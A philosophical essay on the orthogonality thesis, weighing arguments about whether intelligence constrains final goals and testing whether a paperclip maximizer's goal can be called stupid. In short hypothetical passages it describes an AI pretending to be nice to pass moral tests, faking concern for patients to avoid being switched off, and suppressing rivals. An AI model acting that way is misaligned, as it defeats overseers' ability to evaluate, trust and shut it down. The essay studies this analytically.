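Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable to the objection that whatever process produces a superintelligence, perhaps repeated self-improvement, might not be able to produce every goal. He distinguishes two ways this could happen. There might be large categories of goals that no superintelligence built by humans could have, or all such superintelligences might end up with one of a small set of goals.

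He finds it very implausible that a superintelligence could have only a small set of goals. Builders who wanted one with a goal outside that set would always fail, even if they knew about the danger and tried everything they could think of to avoid it. He also thinks the idea depends on flattering words. "All rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds reasonable enough, but "all superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task" sounds ridiculous. He borrows an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. He concedes that his argument is weaker against the more modest idea that a superintelligence could not have some kinds of goal.

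His best argument here concerns an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if somebody took a given action. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI whose goal was to make paperclips. That AI would query the oracle about the consequences of each of its options and choose the one that led to the most paperclips. Together the two would be a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. So anyone who thinks such a maximizer is impossible has to say that oracles are impossible too. That is awkward, because a superintelligence with good goals also has to predict the consequences of its actions, and they would have to hold that nobody could ever put this skill to any other use.

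Someone could object that the oracle would itself have to want something, if only to find out the truth, and that a mind able to answer such questions might refuse to help. That is conceivable, but it is a prediction that all very good forecasting systems will refuse to help with the same kinds of goals, which is very different from the idea that paperclips are a silly thing to want.

Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for AIs that people could build, only to have made it more likely. He argues that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on what final goals such an AI could have. His arguments are all about what could be built, not how likely it is. He says they are useful to designers mainly as a warning that intelligence isn't enough to guarantee good goals.

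### Whether an odd goal costs anything

To support his stronger version, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People who wanted the money would have to work out how many paperclips each plan would produce, and how to find a plan that produced a lot. These are ordinary factual questions. People would also eat, and do whatever else helped them make more paperclips. A mind with the same abilities could answer the same questions without being paid, and act on the answers because it wants paperclips.

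A paperclip maximizer need not be a poor scientist just because it lacks curiosity. If studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent maximizer would notice this and study it. Anyone who says it would do better to be curious is claiming to know a better way of making paperclips than the maximizer does. Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the general point that some instrumental goals, such as staying in existence, are useful for so many final goals that very different agents are likely to share them.

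The comparison with 2 + 2 = 5 fails here. A mind with that belief would make mistakes whenever it had to count, but a mind that wants paperclips can count as well as anyone and know everything a kinder mind knows about which actions have which results.

Yudkowsky's stronger version covers only goals that are tractable in themselves. It excludes making the number of apples on a table both odd and even, for example, which nobody could do however much the aliens paid. He intends the claim to be falsifiable and describes how it could be false. Suppose a superintelligence that made paperclips for their own sake could keep that goal only through a defect that stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay wouldn't need that defect, so it could be more intelligent.

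The example of the aliens doesn't rule this out. The people in it want what people usually want, and they would still have a good reason to make paperclips after thinking hard about their lives, whereas the unpaid mind has to keep its goal without any further reason. Yudkowsky accepts that his claim would fail if it were especially difficult to keep pursuing an odd goal, or to design successors that would pursue it. As evidence that there is no such difficulty, he points to mathematical designs for agents that can reason about their own reasoning and keep their goals, whatever utility function their designers choose. Whether an intelligent agent would reflect on its goal and reject it is a separate question.

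By early 2017, though, the running time of the most advanced of these designs was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements it considered. If the time were exactly 2^(2^n), a statement of size 5 would take about 4 billion steps and one of size 6 about 18 billion billion. The designs are evidence that no law of logic prevents a reflective mind from wanting paperclips, but they are much weaker evidence that a practical mind with that goal would be as efficient as its rivals.

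*Orthogonality is expensive* attributes to a writer called Beren the view that generality takes extra resources, because a specialized system can save effort on patterns that keep recurring. A design that could accept any goal would be at one extreme of the trade-off between generality and efficiency, and it would need a prohibitive amount of resources. This counts against the idea of a universal engine into which somebody could slot any goal. It doesn't show that an engine built for paperclips would be worse than one built for human welfare, and the paperclip engine might well need fewer resources.

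The AI researcher Paul Christiano had a more worrying doubt. In the comments on Arbital, he wrote that 99% confidence in the thesis seemed "clearly crazy" if it meant that agents with odd goals could be as efficient as any others. Even if they only had to be half as efficient, he would go no further than "very likely". He thought human values were much more likely than paperclips to be the exception. The article credits him with a possible reason: a powerful system may only be able to keep its goals steady if they concern its own sensory data, since it can check those goals properly when it retrains itself. The thesis could therefore be false because intelligence rules out good goals, which wouldn't support the view that paperclip maximizers are stupid.

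### Taylor's objections

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* argues at length against Yudkowsky's stronger version. She also rejects the opposite view, that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without bringing all agents into agreement. She calls this relationship "oblique" because goals would be neither at right angles to intelligence nor in line with it.

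One of her arguments is that certain levels of intelligence are hard to combine with certain kinds of values. Suppose somebody prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. A trader can keep swapping their drink around this circle, charging a penny each time, until their money runs out. A highly intelligent agent would probably notice this and make its preferences consistent, so its values would come to look more like a proper utility function. A less intelligent agent couldn't have values like that, because working out the expected utility of everything in a complicated world takes far too much computing. This seems right, but it restricts the form of an agent's values and not their content, since an agent that always prefers more paperclips to fewer is also consistent.

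Another argument is that beliefs and values are partly interchangeable. If an agent doubles the probability of some possible states of the world relative to the rest, and halves the utility of everything that happens in them, the two changes cancel out and it acts exactly as before. In an example with invented numbers, two agents each have to decide whether to build a paperclip factory by a river, where a flood would ruin it, or on a hill.

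| | Probability of flood | Utility of river site (flood, dry) | Utility of hill site (flood, dry) | Expected utility of river site | Expected utility of hill site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1/2 | 0, 100 | 60, 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Second agent | 2/3 | 0, 100 | 30, 60 | 33.3 | 40 |

Both agents build on the hill. The second agent's figure for each option is two-thirds of the first's, so they rank the options the same way. An observer who saw only their choices couldn't tell whether an agent thought floods were likely or cared a lot about what happened in them. Taylor infers that since intelligence clearly affects beliefs, it probably affects values too.

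She rightly considers this argument weaker than the one about consistency. As she says, someone could reply that intelligence changes one part of an agent's beliefs while another part stays fixed along with its values, though she doubts that the parts separate so neatly. The two agents also make different predictions. If floods come half the time, the second agent is wrong about them, and skill at prediction is part of what Bostrom means by intelligence. So there can be grounds for telling beliefs from values even when behaviour doesn't reveal the difference.

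Taylor uses the same idea against Yudkowsky's example of the aliens. She thinks he has replaced a strange desire for paperclips with a strange belief about who will pay for them. More intelligent people would change their beliefs about what the aliens were likely to reward, so they wouldn't go on making paperclips regardless. That is a fair point about people who are waiting to be paid, but Yudkowsky uses the payment only to show that planning for paperclips isn't difficult, and for that he can stipulate that the aliens will pay.

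Taylor's argument about concepts is more persuasive. People usually state goals in terms of the things they think exist, and intelligent agents revise their ideas of what exists. A mind that thought only in terms of fundamental physics might have no natural place for "paperclip" and would have to translate the word into its new terms. Taylor says that nobody has a satisfactory general method for doing this. She suggests that paperclips are a natural goal at roughly the human level of intelligence and an increasingly unnatural one above it. If so, a superintelligence that wanted paperclips would need some extra complexity to keep that goal, contrary to Yudkowsky's stronger version of the thesis. How much extra is unclear, since physicists still use the concept of a chair even though they know that a chair is mostly empty space. The same difficulty applies to "person" and "happiness", so it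 doesn't favour good goals over silly ones.

She also argues that when people think hard about their values, they notice similarities between cases that they had missed, and change their views to fit. Many come to think, for instance, that ordinary caution about small bets makes no sense, or that an exact digital copy of a person would be conscious. Taylor says such views are more common among people who have spent longer on the questions. This is some evidence that thinking changes values, although people who like neat theories may be more likely to spend years on such questions.

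Taylor offers what she calls a very rough guess that intelligence and values are three degrees apart, though she says she isn't sure what question this answers. Together, her arguments give good reason to doubt that goals are entirely independent of intelligence. But they give little reason to expect a very intelligent mind to want anything that people would approve of, and she says explicitly that obliqueness doesn't imply this. In a comment on her essay, the computer scientist Wei Dai concluded that it matters as much as ever which kind of superintelligence people build, as long as superintelligences don't all end up with the same values and humans share, or ought to share, only some of those values.

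### What the AIs that people build will want

Goertzel is willing to grant that superintelligent paperclip maximizers are possible, but thinks this hardly matters. Classical thermodynamics, he says, also allows a person's head to turn spontaneously into a robotic three-headed chicken, and nobody worries about that because it is so unlikely. He wants to know which goals very intelligent minds will probably have in the actual universe. He argues that people will design and teach future AIs, which will then develop through contact with the world, so they won't be random picks from the space of all possible minds.

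He also complains that "level of intelligence" isn't well defined. There may be many kinds of intelligence with no single sensible way to rank them, and some kinds may suit some goals much better than others. This is an objection to drawing the graph at all, and it applies to every version of the thesis. But Bostrom doesn't need an exact scale, only the idea of a mind far better than any human at prediction and planning.

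Goertzel had proposed an alternative earlier, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), a debate with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research organization. Goertzel's "Interdependency Thesis" was that intelligence and final goals are, in practice, "highly and subtly interdependent". He thought that a superintelligence given Bostrom's example goal of calculating pi, and connected to the real world, would very probably end up with some other, "less idiotic" goal, because calculating pi is simple and doesn't need a superintelligence. He didn't explain how that would happen, and the simplicity of a task is a poor reason to expect a mind to abandon it. One reader commented that humans already devote themselves to pi, and that the hobby leads to proofs, new algorithms and specially built supercomputers.

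Muehlhauser suggested replacing the word "intelligence" with "optimization power", an agent's ability to arrange the world according to its preferences. He said that what humans want is complex and fragile, so a superhuman AI will almost certainly be optimizing for something else. This prediction doesn't follow from the mere possibility of minds with odd goals. It depends on how accurately developers can give an AI the goals they intend, and on how closely its goals must match what humans want. Goertzel replied that describing a superhuman mind as an optimizer is like a dog describing a human as an "eating and mating power". Neither gave figures, and Goertzel admitted at the end that both sides' intuitions were stronger than their arguments.

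Bostrom's view doesn't require intelligence and goals to be statistically independent. He says that people can often predict what a superintelligence will want. If its designers are competent, it will probably have the goal they gave it. If it is made by copying a person's brain, it may inherit that person's motives. He also thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human values. If he is right, some goals are more likely than others because of how people build minds.

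*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, gives a different reason to expect intelligence and goals to be related. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality. But AIs may compete, and those that value intelligence and flexibility for their own sake may beat those that value them only as a means. A paperclip maximizer has to preserve its concept of a paperclip whenever its understanding of physics changes radically, and reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. Rivals without these constraints would gradually displace it. On this view, the goal that eventually prevails is increasing intelligence, which might be no better for humans than making paperclips.

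The problem with this argument is that a paperclip maximizer can anticipate the competition. While it has rivals, its best plan is to become as intelligent and adaptable as it can, and it will behave much as they do. Keeping its goal would put it at a disadvantage, but nobody knows how large. It might also win before the disadvantage mattered and then prevent any rivals from arising. The essay accepts that this is the main difficulty, and answers that keeping control of everything forever would itself take a great deal of intelligence. It would, but a paperclip maximizer could be that intelligent. A commenter raised another doubt, citing the success of ants. If small, simple agents could copy themselves quickly and with few resources, they might outcompete very intelligent ones, and selection wouldn't favour intelligence at all.

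*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes Scott Aaronson's reason for rejecting what he calls the practical version of the thesis. If it were true, he thinks, nobody could regard education, knowledge and enlightenment as ways of making people morally better. But education could improve people because of what they already care about. A child who has some sympathy for others may become kinder on learning how others live, while a paperclip maximizer would gain only information from the same lesson. So Aaronson can keep his faith in education even if a machine's goals don't depend on its ability.

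Evidence from existing AI systems bears much more on this question about likelihood than on the others. More capable systems agree better with human moral intuitions, which seems to count against independence. But if Myers and Everett are right that this agreement comes largely from safety training, ability and good behaviour go together because the same companies pay for both. Expensive cars likewise tend to have both powerful engines and good brakes, although the engine doesn't improve the brakes and a manufacturer could leave them out.

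To find out whether ability by itself affects goals, researchers would have to vary one thing at a time. They could give the same safety training to models of different ability, or train equally able models towards different goals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists some results that would count against its position. One is that increasingly capable models keep exactly the targets they were trained on, even as their picture of the world changes. Another is that self-modifying systems protect whatever goals they started with. A third is that agents with narrow, rigid aims do at least as well in complex environments as agents that seek intelligence for its own sake.

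Even clear results of this kind would be hard to extend to a superintelligence. Reflection and self-modification are supposed to matter most in minds far more able than any that researchers could test beforehand, and a trend among weaker systems might stop or reverse. The tests also measure whether a system agrees with people about moral questions, and more than one final goal can lead to that behaviour. As Yudkowsky points out, a paperclip maximizer could work out that it would get more paperclips by pretending to be nice for a while. The more intelligent it was, the better it would pretend, so its test results could improve with its ability while its goal stayed the same.

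## Tests for calling a final goal stupid

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, described a machine devoted to collecting stamps, and viewers told him it would be stupid. He replied that a thing can be stupid only in relation to some standard. A belief is stupid if it goes against the evidence, such as concluding that the day is warm after seeing a snowman outside. An action is stupid in relation to a goal. Going out in the snow without a coat is stupid for somebody who wants to stay warm, but it may suit somebody who has just left a sauna. Instrumental goals can be stupid in the same way. Looking for a pogo stick is a stupid way to reach a distant town but a reasonable way to have fun. Miles said that final goals can't be stupid, because there is nothing to judge them against.

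He also explained that people feel otherwise because humans want similar things, so they call actions stupid without saying which goals they have in mind. By the machine's standards, most human pursuits would look stupid too, because they produce few stamps.

Miles is right about actions and instrumental goals, but there may be ways to judge a final goal too. It might clash with the agent's other goals, depend on a false belief, or differ from what the agent's makers intended. Some philosophers think a final goal can also be bad in itself.

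He also goes slightly too far when he says that if an agent rationally wants to change a goal, that goal was never final. Bostrom describes exceptions. Suppose steel suppliers can inspect a paperclip maximizer's goals and give credit only to agents that value keeping their word for its own sake. The maximizer might get more paperclips by adding honesty to its final goals, so caring only about paperclips can result in fewer of them. This is a real criticism of a final goal, but it depends on the suppliers, and the changed agent would still be a paperclip maximizer, though one that also keeps its word.

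### Incoherence

Preferences are incoherent if they go round in a circle. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a dollar for any swap that gets it a drink it prefers. If it starts with tea, it will pay a dollar to swap the tea for cocoa, another to swap the cocoa for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. It now has tea again and is three dollars poorer, although it agreed to every swap. Philosophers call this a money pump.

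An agent that can see all three offers coming may escape the money pump. If it reaches the last offer, it will accept, because it prefers A to B. So at the second offer it is choosing between keeping C after paying one unit and ending up with A after paying three. It prefers C to A, so it refuses, and if refusing ends the trading, it has paid once for something it wanted. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps to catch agents with foresight. The argument also assumes that the agent minds losing money.

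Some philosophers don't rely on the pump at all. Pacuit's lecture slides, *Rationality* (2010), quote Gerald Gaus's view that coherence is part of what people mean by a fully rational agent. Gaus thinks that someone who blatantly ignored it would be unintelligible to others, whether or not anybody took their money. *Rational choice* proposes the standard that any outcome a rational agent can reach through a sequence of decisions must be one it would have chosen directly from all the outcomes available. The agent in the pump fails this standard because it ends up with A and three units less, which it wouldn't have chosen over keeping A. The paper concludes that the standard places only "weak but non-vacuous constraints" on the choice of ends.

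The paperclip maximizer passes this test, as does any agent that ranks outcomes by a utility function, because a ranking by numerical score can't be circular. An agent that wanted as much agony as possible would also pass.

### False beliefs

A final goal fails this test if the agent has it only because of a false belief and would lose it on learning the truth.

Many apparent examples of stupid final goals are instrumental goals. A man who hoards paperclips because he thinks steel cures arthritis wants health and is wrong about how to get it. But some final goals do depend on beliefs. A woman may treasure a letter for its own sake because she thinks her grandfather wrote it. If she learns it is a forgery, she may stop caring about it, and her attachment could fairly be called a mistake.

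*A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif, 2025) describes a simpler case that the philosopher Sharon Street used to separate mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. Street imagined two organisms with one conscious value each. One values its survival and the other values its own death. If they come across a poisonous plant, the first has a reason not to eat it and the second has a reason to eat it, even if neither knows about the poison. Either could be wrong about the plant, but on Street's view neither is wrong to value what it does, because neither has a second value that could count against the first.

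The paperclip maximizer is in the same position. It may know what paperclips are, how few anyone needs and what everyone would lose if it made more. If it believed that paperclips were objectively important, that belief might be false, but it can want paperclips without believing this. The test can be broadened to cover what an agent would want if it had full information, not just what it would want after losing one false belief.

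### What the designers meant

On another test, a final goal is stupid if it differs from the goal the agent's makers meant it to have. The paperclip-making machine in Bostrom's 2003 example fails this test. Its programmers may have written "as many as possible" without thinking about what that would include. Or they may have given a sensible instruction but failed to transfer it to the machine, as when a machine comes out of training with the goal of making molecular squiggles.

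In both cases the people who built the machine made a mistake, perhaps a stupid one, but it doesn't follow that the machine did. The same machine would pass the test if a paperclip fanatic had built it on purpose, and a kind nurse would fail if a tyrant had produced it by accident while trying to build a torturer. Similarly, parents may have a son so that someone will take over the farm, but that doesn't make it stupid of him to care more about music.

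Anyone who faults the machine's goal must also claim that the machine ought to want what its designers meant, and the example of the tyrant's nurse shows that this isn't always true. Designers could try to build a machine whose final goal was to do what they meant. If that machine filled the world with paperclips, it would be making a mistake by its own standards, but only an ordinary one about how to achieve its goal.

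### Arbitrary distinctions

Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays seems to have a different kind of fault. He doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays, and his indifference, in Parfit's words, is "a bare fact". He treats two pains differently although nothing about them seems to justify it. The test is whether an agent's goals treat things differently when there is no relevant difference between them.

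Street defended him in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). A blog post replying to it, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), separates three versions of the man, which need different treatment.

In Parfit's own version, the man cares about pain normally once Tuesday arrives. On Monday he arranges an agonizing operation for the next day to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday, and at midnight he starts trying to cancel it. As Street observed, his earlier and later selves work against each other. A trader could charge him on Monday to replace the ache with the agony, then charge him again on Tuesday morning to change it back. So one could object to his changing preferences without saying anything about the importance of Tuesdays.

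In Street's version the man, whom she calls Indy, is also indifferent to pain when Tuesday comes. Perhaps because of some peculiar evolutionary history, he goes through a regular cycle in which pain stops bothering him every Tuesday, and he stays calm like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. Indy doesn't seem so irrational when described this way, but the post argues that pain on a Tuesday is a different experience for him. If somebody locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. He may simply prefer to have pain when it won't make him suffer, as anyone would.

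The third version removes this complication. Indy's psychology is the same all week, and his preference is about Tuesday as such. In the post, he must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine will produce the experiences, and if necessary it will make him think that Tuesday is Wednesday, so that he can't distance himself from the pain. If he is truly indifferent to Tuesdays, he will choose the intense suffering, and he will no longer look reasonable. If he chooses Wednesday instead, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all.

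This is a good reply to the comparison with the monk, but the post's verdict on the third man rests on intuition, as it admits. Street could agree that he is very strange and still ask what mistake he has made. He knows all the facts and his preferences are consistent. She accepts the same conclusion in far worse cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, she thinks that a perfectly coherent Caligula who valued other people's suffering above everything would have reasons to torture people for fun. (Kantians disagree, because they think reason itself demands respect for humanity.)

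Street allows that people can have mistaken values, but only when those values conflict with others they hold. Greif argues that her theory doesn't permit even this. He imagines Joe, who values both his long-term health and smoking. If Joe starts from health, he should give up smoking, but if he starts from smoking, he should give up on health. Street says he should start from whichever value is stronger, since it is more truly his. Greif replies that someone who starts from the weaker value is still valuing things, though badly, so Street's rule is an extra norm and not part of what valuing is.

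Greif's objection applies to agents with several values. The paperclip maximizer has only one, so order doesn't matter and no conflict can arise. Any test that judges agents by their own standards has this uncomfortable feature. A woman who neglected her children to make paperclips might fail the test because she loves her children, while a machine that had never cared about anybody would pass.

Street later explored an approach that might apply to more agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she suggested that every agent faces the problem of attachment and loss, and that an ethics of compassion may be the best solution. The maximizer is certainly attached to paperclips in a sense, but it is much less clear whether losing them would be the kind of problem for it that compassion could solve.

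*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* uses Parfit's man, who cares about his pain except on future Tuesdays, as a reason to doubt that any goal can go with any level of intelligence. But even if he is irrational, the paperclip maximizer may not resemble him, because it has no broader concern to which it makes an exception. A machine that wanted paperclips but ignored any made on a Tuesday would be more like him. So a test that rules out only arbitrary exceptions would not rule out the maximizer's goal.

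A wider version of the test would condemn any preference for one thing over another that isn't based on a relevant difference between them. The paperclip maximizer might fail this test because paperclips are no better than staples as things to fill the universe with. But somebody has to decide which differences are relevant. Parents care more about their own child than about another just like her. Most people would rather have had a long, painful operation yesterday than face a short one tomorrow, although that means more pain in total, and philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. The test can't settle such cases without a view about what is worth caring about.

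### Nothing desirable about the object

Some philosophers have asked what it takes for a goal to make sense at all. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined somebody who says that he wants a saucer of mud, but that he doesn't want it for anything. People might guess that the mud symbolizes something, or that he likes the feel of it. If he rejects every such suggestion, Anscombe thought, they can't understand what he means by saying he wants it. This suggests that a final goal fails if nothing desirable about its object could explain why the agent wants it. The standard is lenient, because the object needn't be good overall. Somebody who chooses evil might pass by saying that he loves the freedom of obeying nobody.

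In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn describes a man who is disposed to turn on any radio that he sees is off. The man has no further purpose, such as hearing music or the news or breaking the silence. Quinn argues that this disposition gives him no reason at all to turn radios on.

The paperclip maximizer looks much like this man. It is far more resourceful, but if the man became brilliant at finding and repairing radios, he still wouldn't have a reason to turn them on. Quinn's example also raises a problem for Miles's argument. Miles thinks that actions can be sensible relative to any final goal, but if a bare disposition gives an agent no reason to act, it's unclear why it should make the agent's plans sensible either. Miles can answer that he is only describing how effective the agent is. That is enough to predict what the agent will do, but not to settle whether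 it has a reason to do it.

A case from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) makes the test harder to apply. Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is to count blades of grass in parks and on well-trimmed lawns. The man is otherwise intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls admitted that people would look for another explanation, such as a neurosis that makes him avoid company. But if the man enjoys nothing else and can't change, Rawls thought a plan of life centred on counting grass would be rational for him.

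Rawls's grass counter passes the test because he enjoys counting grass, and enjoyment is an intelligible thing to want. A paperclip maximizer might also pass, then, if it took pleasure in every paperclip. It would still destroy everything else, and people who called the joyless machine stupid would probably call the happy one stupid too. Perhaps they object less to what it wants than to what it will sacrifice. The grass counter harms nobody, and we would judge him very differently if he demolished hospitals to plant more grass.

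The joyless machine fails the test only if being a paperclip isn't a desirable feature. Almost everyone would agree that it isn't, and that pleasure, beauty and friendship are. But this is a judgement about what is desirable, so the test starts from a normative premise. A defender of the machine could say that explanations have to stop somewhere. There may be little to say about why pleasure is worth having except that it is pleasant, and the machine could give the same sort of answer about paperclips. If that answer is worse for paperclips, the reason must be something about value.

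Anscombe herself was asking whether people could understand the man with the mud, not whether his goal was bad. If she is right, it may be a mistake to say that the machine "wants" paperclips, but it would still destroy factories if we stopped using the word.

### Triviality and boredom

Many people have the simpler complaint that making paperclips is boring. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, Shapira asked a writer known as Lumpenspace whether he would see much value in a universe full of tiny paperclips. Lumpenspace said that he wouldn't, but that it would never happen. He said he didn't know what morality a superintelligence would have, only that it would "not have boring goals". But he also said that nobody can predict how a superintelligence thinks, so it is hard to see how he could be so sure that its goals wouldn't be boring.

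Boredom discourages people from repeating something when they could be learning or doing something better. A paperclip maximizer would need neither boredom nor curiosity, because it could try new methods whenever it expected them to produce more paperclips. It would have no reason to get tired of paperclips themselves, because the trillionth adds as much to its utility as the first.

Boredom is also usually a reaction to an activity, and a dull goal may require interesting work. A machine turning a galaxy into paperclips would have to solve problems in physics, engineering and strategy that would fascinate scientists. Caring for a sick relative can involve hours of dull work, and few people think this makes it stupid.

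A more exact version of the complaint is that the goal is too simple. Simplicity can be partly measured by applying Kolmogorov complexity, which Legg and Hutter used to weight environments, to a precise description of the goal. The Kolmogorov complexity of a description is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No program can calculate this length in general, but compressing the description gives an upper limit, which is the length of the compressed version plus the program that unpacks it. Compression can therefore show that some goals are simple, but there is no equally general way to prove that a goal is complex, because a shorter program might always exist.

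Judging a goal by its simplicity also requires deciding whether to measure the goal itself, the plans for achieving it, or the universe that would result. The paperclip maximizer's goal is simple if it already has a good model of the world that lets it identify paperclips, but its plans may be extremely complicated. The universe it is trying to create would be monotonous, and a short program could describe most of it.

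Even if everyone agreed on how to measure complexity, it would be a poor guide to whether a goal was worthwhile. "Nobody should ever catch smallpox again" is about as simple as "there should be as many paperclips as possible", since both specify how much of one kind of thing there should be. Yet it was an excellent goal, and people achieved it in the 1970s. A goal can also be complex and pointless. Suppose somebody tossed a coin a trillion times and then tried to lay out a trillion black and white pebbles in the order of the results. A full description of that goal would almost certainly need about a trillion bits, because random sequences can't be compressed much, which would make it more complex than any goal a human has had.

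Kolmogorov complexity may fail as a test because it gives randomness a high score. The computer scientist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth, which is roughly how long the shortest program that produces something takes to run. A row of zeros and a row of coin tosses both score low, since a program can print either quickly. But a pointless goal can have great logical depth. For example, somebody could invent a board game with a few arbitrary rules and set out to list the best move in every possible position. A short program could produce that list, but it might have to run for longer than the age of the universe.

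Someone who calls paperclips trivial may just mean that they don't matter much. That is probably true, but on that reading triviality restates the judgement that the tests were supposed to explain, so it isn't a separate test.

### Nozick's conditions

The philosopher Robert Nozick made an unusually thorough attempt to say what else rationality might demand. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he called instrumental rationality the default theory, because every theory of rationality includes it and any theory that asks for more has to justify doing so. He went on to propose 23 conditions for rational preferences. Pacuit's slides include these:

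- The agent's preferences fit together, so they don't go round in circles.
- She doesn't want something while also wanting not to want it.
- Her preferences and desires are in equilibrium with her beliefs about what caused them.
- She has no goal that she knows she can't reach by any route, however long.
- Some of her goals are stable.
- If she prefers x to y, then she would reverse the preference for a small gain, or she has a reason to prefer x, or she has a reason to prefer having that preference.

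These conditions go further than Hume, who thought that no desire could be contrary to reason, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. They count against somebody who longs to smoke and also longs to be free of that longing. They also count against Armstrong's agent that tries to disprove modus ponens, if it becomes certain that it can't succeed. Nozick also held that preferring to be dead, for no reason at all, is irrational, because an agent has to be alive to make any choices. He would therefore criticize Street's organism that values its own death. That seems harsh if the organism has no other preferences, since it then has nothing to stay alive for.

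The paperclip maximizer easily meets most of the conditions. Its preferences are coherent and stable, it can always make progress, and it doesn't want to lose its goal. Learning that it wants paperclips because of a programmer's mistake wouldn't unsettle its preferences, because it doesn't care where its desire came from. A person who discovers that an advertisement caused her craving may start to lose it, but that is because she also wants her desires to have respectable origins.

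The maximizer has more trouble meeting the requirement to have reasons for its preference. It won't switch to preferring staples for a small gain, because it would then make fewer paperclips, and it may be unable to say why paperclips are better than staples. But it has a reason to keep its preference, since an agent that prefers paperclips will make more of them. This is enough to meet the requirement on a lenient reading.

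A stricter reading would require a reason that doesn't come from the preference itself. The maximizer would fail, because its only reason to keep wanting paperclips is that wanting them leads to more paperclips. But this reading assumes that wanting something for its own sake isn't enough, and it needs an account of which other reasons count. Saying that pleasure counts and the shape of a paperclip doesn't would rely on the same premise as in the case of the radio man. So Nozick's conditions can rule out some confused or self-defeating preferences, but they rule out a clear-headed paperclip maximizer's preference only if they include a view about what is worth wanting.

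### The tests compared

The table uses the version of Parfit's man whose preferences stay the same all week, and assumes that the paperclip maximizer takes no pleasure in its work. It shows only the stricter reading of Nozick's demand for reasons. Every test that classes the paperclip goal as stupid needs a normative premise, including those that start from a measurable fact.

| Test | Tuesday man | Radio man | Grass counter | Paperclip maximizer | Premise needed to condemn paperclips |
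|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherence | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | None would be enough |
| False belief | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | None, unless it believes that paperclips are objectively important |
| Designers' meaning | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Fails if its makers meant something else | A machine ought to want what its makers meant |
| Arbitrary exception | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | None would be enough |
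| Any arbitrary preference | Fails | Fails | Passes, because he enjoys it | Fails | Being a paperclip isn't a difference that matters |
| Nothing desirable | Passes | Fails | Passes, because he enjoys it | Fails | Being a paperclip isn't a desirable feature |
| Low complexity | Unclear | Fails | Fails | Fails | Simple goals are worse than complex ones |
| Nozick's demand for reasons | Fails | Fails | Passes, because he enjoys it | Fails | Wanting something for its own sake isn't reason enough |

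## Definitions of intelligence and wisdom that grade goals

Every test that condemned the paperclip maximizer's goal needed a premise about what is worth wanting. Anyone who accepts such a premise can put it straight into a definition of intelligence. Let c be an agent's competence, meaning its ability to achieve whatever goals it has, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let g be the agent's final goal, and let w(g) be the worth of that goal, also from 0 to 1. Then multiply the two:

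G = c × w(g)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a paperclip maximizer has a competence of 0.95 and a goal worth 0. It scores 0.95 × 0 = 0. A middling doctor has a competence of 0.4, and her final goal, for her patients to be well, is worth 0.8. She scores 0.32, so this definition ranks her as more intelligent than the maximizer, even though it could outwit everyone on Earth.

Now let a paperclip fanatic choose the worths. He gives paperclips 1 and patients 0.1.

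| Agent | Competence | Worth of goal (first version) | Score | Worth of goal (fanatic's version) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Doctor | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The ranking reverses, and the fanatic hasn't misapplied the definition, which needs a value for w(g) but doesn't supply one. A less extreme view can also reverse the ranking. If the doctor's score stays at 0.32, the machine scores higher when someone puts the worth of paperclips above about 0.34. Showing that this person is wrong requires an argument about what paperclips are worth, which the formula doesn't contain.

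The choice of definition also doesn't change what the machine can do. A machine that scores 0 can still invent new technologies and talk its way past a guard.

G has to use the worth of the agent's own final goal, so whoever calculates G has to find out what the agent really wants. A paperclip maximizer that expected people to switch off low scorers would pretend to care about patients. If people believed it, they would give it a score of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, more than twice the doctor's.

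Even people who agree that healing is better than making paperclips would struggle to fill in w for every goal. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of buying something. A shopper may care about price, safety, beauty, reliability and sustainability, and the list grows the longer she thinks about it. Even if she stopped at 24 criteria, she couldn't say exactly how elegant a product was, or whether sustainability mattered three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. Heylighen also thinks that people are unaware of most of their values, so any formula they write down will leave some out, just as King Midas forgot that he wanted to eat when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold.

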